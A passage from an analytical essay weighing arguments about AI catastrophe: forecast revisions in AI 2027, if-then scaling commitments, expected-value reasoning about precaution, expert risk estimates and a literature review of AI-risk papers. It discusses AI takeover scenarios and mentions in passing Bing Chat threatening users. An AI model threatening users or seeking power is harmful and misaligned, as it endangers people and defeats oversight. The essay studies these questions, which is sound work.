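4. If they carry on, the AI kills everyone. If they slow down, humanity survives, but a few people end up with enormous power.

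The scenario is written as a story in the present tense, which leaves no natural place for an "if". After fifty pages about fictional companies, the ending can feel like news. Each added detail also makes the whole story less likely, even if it makes the story sound more plausible. But the scenario has two endings, so the plot does include the largest "if", whether people choose to slow down.

Some newspapers left out the uncertainty in the forecasts. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, the forecasters complained that several newspapers had compared their old most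 likely date with their new median.

The most likely date and the median date can be very different. Suppose a builder will most likely finish your kitchen in June but could easily overrun by a year. The median, the date with even odds of finishing before or after it, might be September. Someone who heard "June" in spring and "September" in summer would think the work had slipped, even if nothing had changed. Part of the reported delay was real, and part came from comparing a most likely date with a median.

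But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of real events at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

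One of the methods in that update is simple enough to work through. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u is now 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a u of 20. The wait in months is then

5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)),

which is about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. But he thinks u could be as low as 1.04, and at that value the wait is 44 months, until the spring of 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up. It's better evidence than two points on a graph of spelling devices, but it's still an extrapolation from a short and rather soft series.

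The group has also graded the scenario, and thinks the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents, although the blog's author helped write the scenario. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China hasn't merged its AI projects into one national effort. Correct predictions about coding give little support to the scenario's ending, just as a forecaster can predict a company's sales correctly for two years and still be quite wrong about whether it will go bankrupt.

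The most interesting revision restores an "if" that the forecasts had partly dropped. In August 2026 the group admitted that it had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, while some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. To its credit, the group now says that every forecast is conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is important because it is the one that policy could change.

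The group has also moved from exploring a future to giving advice. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The recommendation does well on whether the action would affect the "if", since its purpose is delay. But a treaty that works in a story isn't evidence that it would work between real governments, so the plan needs other support, such as research on how each country could check how the other was using its chips.

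### Rules that wait for a test result

AI developers have taken the word "if" more literally than anyone else in this debate. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, popularised the name "if-then commitments" for them in 2024. The reasoning is roughly this:

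1. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, releasing it without certain safeguards could do great harm.
2. Tests can detect the ability before the harm happens.
3. The developer can have the safeguards ready in time, or can wait until it does.
4. So the developer should test each model, and hold back any that has the ability until the safeguards are in place.

This is close to what the logic of conditional duties recommends. A company can accept the conditional today, whatever it thinks about the future, and its duty to act begins when a test shows that the condition is met. Nobody has to forecast when a model will be able to help someone build a biological weapon. Tests and safeguards take time to develop, so work on them is still useful now.

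The method can also handle uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make such weapons, although it hadn't established that it did. Like the driver at the blind intersection, Anthropic responded to a real chance of danger.

Nordmann worried about people who drop the "if", but he didn't consider that a company could make an if-then commitment and drop the "then" once the condition is met. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new policy drops Anthropic's earlier promise to stop on its own whenever its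 safeguards fell behind.

Karnofsky had explained the thinking behind this sort of change in a 2025 interview, which a commenter quotes under the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. Speaking only for himself, he said he would not use a capability threshold to decide whether to pause. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, he would ask what a pause would achieve, including whether other companies would follow or just laugh.

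That is a reasonable thing to ask, and it adds another condition to the commitment: if the model is dangerous, and if others will stop too, then stop. Every company can set this condition, so they might all carry on even if each would prefer a general halt. A shared rule would solve the problem, but by September 2026 the companies didn't have one. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established".

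So the reasoning does well on all four questions, but the premise that a developer can wait has become the doubtful one. Developers have since made it clear that this depends on their competitors.

### The optimists and the charge of murder

Nordmann aimed his objection at promoters of a technology as well as its opponents. The best place to try it on AI's promoters is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. His firm invests in AI companies. One passage argues roughly as follows:

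1. AI can save lives, for instance by preventing car crashes and pandemics.
2. So any slowing of AI will cost lives.
3. To let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

Nordmann's immortality example, in which anyone who doubts that researchers can defeat ageing is complicit in murder, looked like a caricature in 2007, but Andreessen's argument is close to it. His argument changes "can" to "will" between its first and second steps and leaves out several conditions. The research has to succeed, and people have to get the benefit. The delayed AI also has to be the one that would have helped, whereas delaying an image generator by three months probably wouldn't kill anyone.

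Andreessen's argument has one advantage over Nordmann's example, because he accuses people who get in the way, and holding back a lifeguard is worse than doubting that she will reach the swimmer. But with a lifeguard you can see both the rescuer and the person drowning. We don't normally call a drug regulator a murderer for asking for another trial, even if the drug turns out to work and some patients died waiting, because the same rule keeps other patients from dying of drugs that don't work.

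The passage also leaves out the deaths that releasing an AI could cause. If it's murder to withhold an AI that would have saved people, it should also be murder to release one that kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares could then accuse Andreessen of murder, with far more victims. Both accusations depend on forecasts, so we still have to ask which forecast is better.

A careful optimist could drop the accusation and say that AI has a good chance of speeding up medical research, so each year of delay would probably lead to preventable deaths, and anyone who wants a delay should take those deaths into account. This argument still treats the speed-up as an "if". It has some support, since AI systems already do research at a high level in some fields, although medicine also depends on trials that take years. It also identifies a real harm of a ban, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the benefits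 of a ban outweigh it.

Supporters of delay also make promises. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance need to avoid the risks first. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in his group's plan, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown. This forecast is at least as bold as anything in Andreessen's manifesto, and readers who want evidence for the manifesto's claims should want it here too.

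### How the arguments compare

| Argument | Does the "if" survive? | What supports it? | Would the action affect it? | Can we act usefully now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two premises (Müller and Cannon) | Yes, as a possibility | Definitions and thought experiments | No action proposed | No action proposed |
| Six premises (Carlsmith) | Yes, with a number on each | Good evidence on ability, little on seizing power | Left open in 2021 | Left open in 2021 |
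| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Companies are trying to build it; the certainty of death rests on analogies | Yes, if countries comply | Yes, before anyone builds it |
| *AI 2027* and its sequel | Partly; the authors restored one "if" in 2026 | Coding trends, which say little about the ending | Yes, if the treaty works | Yes |
| If-then commitments | Yes | Tests of each model | Yes, while companies keep them | Yes |
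| Andreessen | No | Some evidence of benefits, none that every delay costs lives | It would hasten the dangers as well as the benefits | Yes, for specific uses that work |

A problem with one of these arguments doesn't always affect the others. If the automated coder arrives in 2032, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the date, but Yudkowsky and Soares never gave one. If Müller and Cannon are right about the word "intelligence", the commitments aren't affected, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons doesn't depend on what intelligence is. But evidence that developers could reliably control a very capable system's goals would weaken nearly all of the arguments. It would lower the probability of Carlsmith's third premise, remove the main reason for a ban and make the worse ending of *AI 2027* much less likely. The commitments would still have a purpose, since a person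 can misuse an AI system that does exactly what it's told.

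## Acting on a low or unknown probability

It could make sense to act even if nobody ever shows that an AI catastrophe is likely, just as the driver at the blind intersection should slow down for a car that probably isn't there. This is probably the best reply to Nordmann, who disagreed with Nick Bostrom about how much someone must prove before other people should pay attention.

### What Bostrom claimed about 2050

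In the 2006 passage, Bostrom writes that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. He adds that the assumption that there will be no human-level AI by 2050 "could well turn out to be false". Nordmann calls this an inference "from lack of certainty to equiprobability", that is, from not knowing whether something will happen to giving it a fifty-fifty chance.

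The wording doesn't support that charge. Bostrom warns against taking either assumption for granted, which doesn't make them equally probable. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30 per cent chance of an infection shouldn't assume that the patient has it or that he doesn't. The opposite of "impossible or thousands of years away" would be true if somebody built the machine in 2900, so even if you read the sentence as fifty-fifty, you can't infer from it how likely the machine is by 2050.

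Nordmann also paraphrases the passage as saying that we should take anything seriously unless we are sure it's impossible. This paraphrase is closer, but "could well" is a stronger claim than "might conceivably", and the passage he quotes gives no evidence for the stronger claim.

Bostrom had given some evidence earlier, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000). There he used almost the same words and then estimated the processing power of a human brain at between 100 million and 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He expected an IBM supercomputer to reach 1 billion MIPS in about 2005. The upper estimate is a hundred times higher, which takes between six and seven doublings, so at one doubling every two years a machine would reach it in about 2018. On software he offered only what he called general plausibility arguments. Researchers might copy the brain's learning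 methods, or use nanomachines to take a frozen brain apart and record every connection. Companies have since made a lot of progress with a different method, training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Bostrom's case was reasonable on hardware and thin on software, and he concluded only that nobody had grounds to dismiss the possibility.

Nordmann's complaint about the burden of proof is fairer, because people who want public attention for a danger have to make their case. But how strong a case they need depends on what they are asking for. Someone who wants a worldwide ban needs much better evidence than Bostrom did, because he was asking philosophers to think about something, which costs a few salaries.

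### A rule with four numbers

We can make this more exact. Acting is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of the risk that the action would remove, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of acting, including the attention it takes away from other problems. (The earlier version of this rule combined r and L into one number, the harm that an early start would prevent.)

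Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of everyone alive. A government is considering a monitoring programme that would remove 1 per cent of the risk. The programme would cost $800 million and take experts and officials away from other work worth $200 million. If health programmes in poor countries could save one life for every $5,000, that $1 billion could save 200,000 lives, so C is 200,000 lives. These figures are illustrative.

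If p is 1 per cent, the monitoring programme saves 0.01 × 0.01 × 800 million = 80,000 lives on average, so the government should spend the money on health. If p is 10 per cent, the programme saves 800,000 and is well worth funding. The two options are equally good when p is 2.5 per cent. Anyone who reasoned from ignorance to fifty-fifty would expect the programme to save 4 million lives and would approve it, so the mistake Nordmann describes would be serious.

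A much smaller probability is enough to justify acting when acting requires almost no sacrifice. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson imagines a visitor to a weapons factory who picks up a newly finished pistol and puts it to his head for fun. A companion tells him not to pull the trigger because the pistol may be loaded. Nobody needs to estimate the probability, since the visitor gives up nothing by leaving the trigger alone and doing so removes the whole risk.

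People argue mostly about the probability p, but r, the share of the risk that the programme removes, matters just as much. If the programme removed only 0.1 per cent of the risk, p would have to be 25 per cent to justify it. r can even be negative, for instance if a law slowed down only careful developers and let careless ones take the lead.

### When it's better to wait

So far the government has had to choose between acting now and never acting. Often it can also wait and learn more.

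If p is 5 per cent, starting the same programme now saves 400,000 lives on average at a cost of 200,000, a net gain of 200,000. Now suppose that a test in three years will show whether the probability is 10 per cent or zero, and that the two results are equally likely. If the government waits, half the time it finds there is no danger and spends nothing. The other half of the time it starts the programme and gains 800,000 − 200,000 = 600,000 lives. The average gain from waiting is 300,000, so waiting is better.

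But this assumes that a late start works as well as an early one. If the programme takes ten years to build and the disaster would come in six, the government gains nothing by waiting and should start today. In this example, waiting is better only if a late start would remove more than three-quarters as much risk as an early one.

If the slowest part of the work costs only $100 million, the government could also do that part now and the rest only after a bad test result. If this keeps the programme on schedule, the average gain is 290,000 lives, almost as much as if there had been no hurry.

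Precautions can also be hard to undo, which is another drawback of acting early. Hansson describes how countries in the early 1980s banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when he wrote. Genetic engineers lifted a precaution sooner. In July 1974 they voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in February 1975 a conference agreed on safeguards and let the work resume. Even so, Hansson complains that some activists and ethicists still write as if nobody knew the effects of genetic modification.

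### Roache's case for unlikely outcomes

Rebecca Roache's reply to Nordmann fits this way of thinking. In King and colleagues' summary, her main argument is that some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very good, and we should work out which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones. That takes moral judgement, so in her view ethicists should consider future possibilities. If they only dealt with problems that had already arrived, science would develop without moral guidance. She therefore thinks the debate should be about value rather than speculation.

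Roache gives the example of a child trapped in a cave who is probably already dead. Most of us would be horrified if somebody called off the search because the odds were poor. King and colleagues answer by adding children in other caves, some with better chances, and too few rescuers to reach them all. Then the rescuers should go first to the children they are most likely to save. This is a good answer, but it's an argument about C, and Roache can accept it, since she agrees that some possibilities are too unlikely to be worth the resources.

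Her other example is bacteria that resist every antibiotic, which she treats as a future problem that deserves work now. King and colleagues point out that resistance was already killing people. Patients infected with MRSA, a resistant strain, were more likely to die than similar patients with an ordinary strain, even while one drug still worked against it. So the example is poor, but they concede that we would be right to prepare for total resistance even if it weren't hurting anyone yet.

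John Weckert and James Moor take a stricter position in a 2007 paper on nanotechnology. They defend a version of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that we shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before guarding against a serious threat. One question the principle raises, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is how plausible the threat has to be. Weckert and Moor answer that only credible threats count. Roache objects that this ignores some unlikely but severe risks that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include.

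Who is right depends on what "credible" means. If it means "likely", Roache is right, because a one-in-a-thousand chance that a dam will burst is reason enough to have an engineer inspect it. But if it means that somebody can point to a precedent or a plausible mechanism, the limit is sensible, because it would exclude invented probabilities without excluding small ones.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

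Without some limit like this, the rule can justify almost anything. Suppose you count everyone who might ever live and put the loss from human extinction at 10¹⁸ lives. A chemist is about to make a new compound, and somebody says there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that it will cause human extinction. The expected loss is a million lives, so under the rule we should stop her. But nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, and at one in a quadrillion the expected loss is only a thousand lives. King and colleagues note that the same reasoning would forbid all chemical synthesis, since any new substance might conceivably destroy the ozone layer.

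Hansson calls these "mere possibility arguments" and points out that you can construct an unlimited number of them on either side of any question. The chemist could reply that her compound has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity. Someone might say that the MMR vaccine could cause autism, although studies have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In that sense, it could also prevent autism. People who hear only one possibility may think that caution favours one side.

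Hansson thinks we can dismiss many of these arguments by looking at the science. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. Roache had mentioned a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the plaintiffs feared might destroy the planet. Hansson answers that particles from space have always struck the Earth with as much energy or more. In both cases the evidence made the probability p so small that nobody had to argue about L.

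### What the experts estimate

AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe far above one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, their warnings would deserve no more attention than polywater. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

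AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the median answers from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports individual estimates, including those of Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.

| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
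| Median expert, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Median researcher, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | Depends on the question | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | Not given | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | Catastrophe | Not given | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% |

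The highest figure is about 300 times the lowest, but much of that gap comes from asking different questions. The median expert's answers range from 0.08 to 10 per cent, depending on the date and the speed of progress. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people who talk about "doom" mean literal extinction and others don't. The slow-progress scenario looks doubtful, since Axios reports that AI has become much more autonomous and much better at speeding up AI research within a year.

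Even the lowest figure, 0.08 per cent, is one chance in 1,250 within about four years. People routinely take precautions against smaller risks, so the objection about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to these estimates. The case for precautions doesn't depend on astronomical stakes either, since the 800 million deaths in the example were all of people alive today. With the rapid-progress figure for 2100, the monitoring programme saves four times as many lives as it loses. With the slow-progress figure of 2 per cent, it saves 160,000, slightly fewer than it loses. The decision then depends on how fast AI will improve, and people can look for evidence about that.

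The objection does apply to anyone who says that so many future people are at stake that AI should come first even if the risk is one in a billion. Someone who distrusts that argument can still take a 5 per cent risk seriously.

### When nobody can check the number

A plausible probability estimate can rest on very little evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimating this risk "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate it. An insurer can use last year's house fires to estimate fire risk, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count.

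Axios reports that inside an AI company, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, using the figure this way is close to the mistake Nordmann thought he had found in Bostrom. Someone who turns "I don't know" into 10 per cent has no more evidence than someone who turns it into 50. Outsiders naturally take the figure as a measured risk, like the failure rate of an aircraft.

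But an unknown probability isn't zero, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. It can use the rule backwards, by working out how high p would have to be for the action to be worthwhile and then asking whether anyone has good reason to think it's lower. For the monitoring programme the figure is 2.5 per cent, and the experts' medians fall on both sides of it, so a confident refusal would be hard to defend. If the programme cost ten times as much, p would have to be 25 per cent, and only Amodei's estimate in the table reaches that.

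This doesn't help much when r is also a guess. None of these experts estimated how much a particular law or research project would reduce the danger, and that may be even harder to estimate than the danger itself.

### Asking for evidence first

Some people think governments should wait for better evidence before acting. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

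Casper and colleagues reply that governments that insist on evidence before regulating may never get it, because the companies have much of it and can choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this argument, because Anthropic looked for its cases only after OpenAI had reported one, although it did disclose them.

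They also warn against relying on a good record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings about the tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it's a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules, including registering large models with the government, letting outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of the 15 by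 February 2025.

In the example, this corresponds to doing the easy part now. The rules would impose little burden and give everyone a better estimate of p. Nordmann should welcome them too, since he advised Bostrom to seek better information about the programmes already under way.

Casper and colleagues play down the burdens a little too readily. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form that a few large companies fill in. Independent risk assessments are more demanding, though the biggest developers had already promised to carry out risk assessments.

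Their comparison with tobacco is also weaker than they suggest. The tobacco industry used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers hadn't disclosed ties to AI companies. That is a good reason to check who is asking for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. People who warn of risks can also have interests. According to Axios, some readers saw Hubinger's statement as "fear marketing" in the weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

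The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests, because the seventeen researchers set their high standard only for policies that are hard to reverse, and Casper and colleagues mostly recommend policies that aren't. A policy such as an international ban is a harder case because it is costly and could take years to negotiate. Waiting for evidence before pursuing such a policy is reasonable only if the evidence comes early enough to act on.

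The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters disagreed about this. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. But optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to respond. If ten years separated the first such disaster from a much larger one, governments might have time to negotiate a treaty in between, but if the gap were six months, they would need to have started before the first.

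## Undefined terms, doubtful numbers and missing institutions in writing on AI risk

An estimate of 5 or 10 per cent is useful only if people know what event it describes and where the number came from. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think that much of the academic writing about AI catastrophe makes neither clear, and that it ignores the society in which companies would build and use the AI. They quote Nordmann on foreshortening the conditional, and their literature review applies his critique to AI more fully than any other work.

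### Eighty-one papers

On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". The search returned 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, then dropped 29 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81.

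They had three questions:

- How do the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk?
- How do they deal with time, probability and plausibility?
- What do they say about the material, economic and political conditions that AI depends on?

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, and a good number mention consciousness or sentience. Probability calculations are very common, but almost no paper discusses the conditions. They conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize.

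The sample limits what Bareis and colleagues can conclude. They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be argued more carefully, but much of the best-known writing on AI risk consists of preprints, reports, books and forum posts. Carlsmith first published his six premises as a report, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book, and the AI Futures Project put its scenario on a website. A search of journals would not have found any of the three, even if the book and the scenario had existed in 2024. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases don't cover every view in the field, and they suspect that critics of AI risk arguments mostly publish elsewhere too.

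They also describe their results with words like "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so readers can't easily tell whether a fault appears in 30 papers or 70. *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) names the 81 papers for anyone who wants to count.

The paper's introduction lists the investor Marc Andreessen among the people whose ties to JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking. This is a strange choice, since Andreessen has called slowing AI down a form of murder. Nordmann also criticised promoters and opponents of a technology together, but he accused them of sharing an assumption about the future, not a political agenda.

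### What "superintelligence" has to mean

Some of the definitions in the sample are very loose. One author divides the future into the periods before and after machines acquire self-consciousness, and another expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues complain that such writers treat machine consciousness as only a matter of time, although philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether better algorithms could ever produce it. They think AGI is more a mindset than a theory. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) similarly complains that vague terms like "superintelligence" leave room for unfounded claims by alarmists and utopians alike.

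Nordmann's deeper objection is that some of these futures are unintelligible. He says we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, because we always imagine from our own point of view. Even someone who wishes he didn't have his body wants something better for himself.

If we try to picture an improved humanity, we might want more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, but we have no way to judge whether a world full of them would be better. Nordmann wonders whether they would start beating each other up. It's much easier to wish you could play the piano like Glenn Gould, because you already know what practising and learning are like.

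People who want to improve human beings by technical means have to treat a person as a system of separate functions and improve these one at a time, for example by making someone stronger or smarter. Nordmann accepts that we can make sense of this, but he thinks it leaves out what it means for a person to flourish, which depends on the world that person lives in.

In a footnote, Nordmann considers the reply that an enthusiast could admit she can't imagine the transformed self and welcome the transformation for that reason, as people welcome falling in love. He answers that she still needs some idea of the result if she expects technology to make her less limited.

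This is a good objection to promises of a better kind of being, and it applies to some writing about AI. In one of the 81 papers, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that because humanity might die out, we should start thinking of humanoid robots as "heirs" who would carry on the best of our species. We would need the vantage point that Nordmann says we lack to judge whether the robots had the best of us.

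The AI risk argument needs much less than this. A camper who hears a bear outside her tent has reason to worry if she knows that it is stronger than she is and may want her food. She doesn't have to know what it's like to be a bear, or whether bears are an improvement on people. Similarly, someone can worry about an AI system because of what it can do and what it seems to be trying to do. Describing a person as a set of functions may leave out what matters most about them, but an AI system is a technical system, and its functions are what could hurt us.

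Bareis and colleagues quote a definition of this kind from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who describes systems that are better than humans in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, and fairly competent in many others. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, and researchers can test for most of the abilities it lists. Bareis and colleagues object that such definitions borrow their categories from engineering, and that authors then start describing people as if they were machines. That may be a fair criticism of how those authors think about people, but it doesn't make the definition unclear.

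A better criticism is that "better than humans" is ambiguous. It could mean better than an average person, better than the best expert, or better than everyone put together, including governments and companies with their own AI tools. A system that could out-hack any individual might still lose to a thousand security engineers using slightly weaker systems. The AI risk argument depends on something close to the strongest meaning, while most of the evidence is about the weaker ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 shows that an AI can surpass the best human experts at a task, but not that one could defeat a society trying to stop it.

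Grba's objection to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is less successful. He says there is no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose on its own. He may well be right, but in the usual argument power is only a means to whatever other goal the system has.

He has a stronger point about alignment. Engineers often write as if human interests were compatible and they only had to transfer them to a machine, but people want conflicting things, so "misaligned" is incomplete until somebody says whose interests the system fails to serve. This matters a great deal for an AI that gives political advice or allocates hospital beds, but less for the worst outcomes. Nearly everyone wants not to be killed, so we can call a system that kills everyone misaligned without agreeing on anything else.

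A few papers in the sample avoid the problem by starting from what needs protecting. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose basing regulation on rights such as the right to life and the right not to be tortured. Their approach doesn't depend on how we distinguish AI from other software, and it could cover a robotic cleaner as well as a future superintelligence. It makes clear what counts as harm, but regulators would still have to decide which systems to inspect before anyone had been harmed, which would require some description of dangerous abilities.

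### Numbers and deadlines

The forecasts in the sample vary a lot in tone. Dung argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100. Turchin gives a 5 per cent probability that AGI will arrive within a few years. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that building AGI out of language models could reduce the chance of a misalignment catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent.

Bareis and colleagues think that figures like these make the people who offer them look like experts on the future, because numbers sound precise and impartial. A number can also make action seem necessary. If someone claims that a safety measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage, readers may feel obliged to support the measure before asking where the percentage came from.

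Bareis and colleagues make a similar complaint about writers who say that there may be very little time. They argue that such claims give readers the impression of a closing window, while the literature doesn't make clear which warning signs to look for. Émile Torres, for example, suggested that AGI might be only a "momentary flash" between AI less capable than people and superintelligence, and Yudkowsky has said that clear evidence of AGI might not appear until two years before it arrives.

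Some of the numbers do have little evidence behind them, as critics complain, but giving a number can also make a weak argument easier to attack. Carlsmith gave one of his premises a probability of 40 per cent, so a critic could reply that it should be 5 per cent and work out what difference that makes. Bareis and colleagues also judge probability when they say that these futures aren't plausible enough to be a priority, but they don't give a number. We therefore can't tell whether they mean one chance in 20 or one in a million, and a government might reasonably act on the first and ignore the second.

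They also do not show that the numbers mislead anyone. They infer the effect on readers from the texts, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but does not test it. To test it, a researcher could give one group an article that says "10 per cent" and another group the same article with "a real possibility" instead, then ask both groups how much evidence they think the author has.

A claim that the window is closing can make people feel rushed and still be right. A doctor who says that a stroke patient has only a few hours also creates urgency, but can explain what happens to the brain in those hours. A forecaster who says that time is short should likewise be able to explain what harm the delay would do, and should say what we would expect to see if there were plenty of time. The idea of a flash has become less convincing because AI has improved in public over several years, giving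 people a chance to notice, though we can't infer from this how much time is left.

### Who gains from a warning

As Nordmann and Rip argued about nanotechnology, ethicists can lend a technology credibility just by discussing it. They added that nobody had much incentive to check the promises made about nanotechnology, and suggested that ethicists start by looking at how journalists, university press offices and scientists described it.

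Bareis and colleagues think the incentives are worse in AI, because the companies that build it also own social media platforms and research units. If such a company says AI could get out of control, it can be sure journalists and politicians will pay attention.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology but judges it bad instead of good. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI, noting that people who warn that a technology could ruin everyone are often selling something.

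Shoshana Zuboff warned that targeted advertising would let technology companies control people like puppets. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar answers that she gave too much credence to the people selling the adverts, since research has found that this kind of targeting has modest effects, if any. Her warning repeated the companies' exaggerated claims about their own power.

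According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often prefer to study heavily promoted inventions that few people use yet. His complaint still applies to superintelligence, which nobody has built, but no longer to chatbots, since OpenAI alone had about 400 million users by early 2025.

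Other critics have judged warnings of extinction by standards taken from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that people who want to reach an understanding, and not just to get their way, have to say what is true, mean what they say, and respect norms that fit the situation. The critics conclude that the warnings fail all three requirements:

- Truth: thinking can't be explained by the physical workings of a brain alone, so it's a mistake to expect engineers to build a machine that thinks.
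- Sincerity: many of the people issuing the warnings would profit from AI.
- Norms: the warnings rest on Western and utilitarian values that much of the world has never accepted.

The critics' best evidence is about sincerity. OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. But the critics admit that they can't know what anyone really believes and that some of the speakers probably mean what they say. Their argument about truth does little to weaken the AI risk argument, because a machine that can shut down a power station is dangerous whether or not philosophers agree to call it intelligent. The AI risk argument also doesn't depend on utilitarian or Western values, since people with other values object to being killed too.

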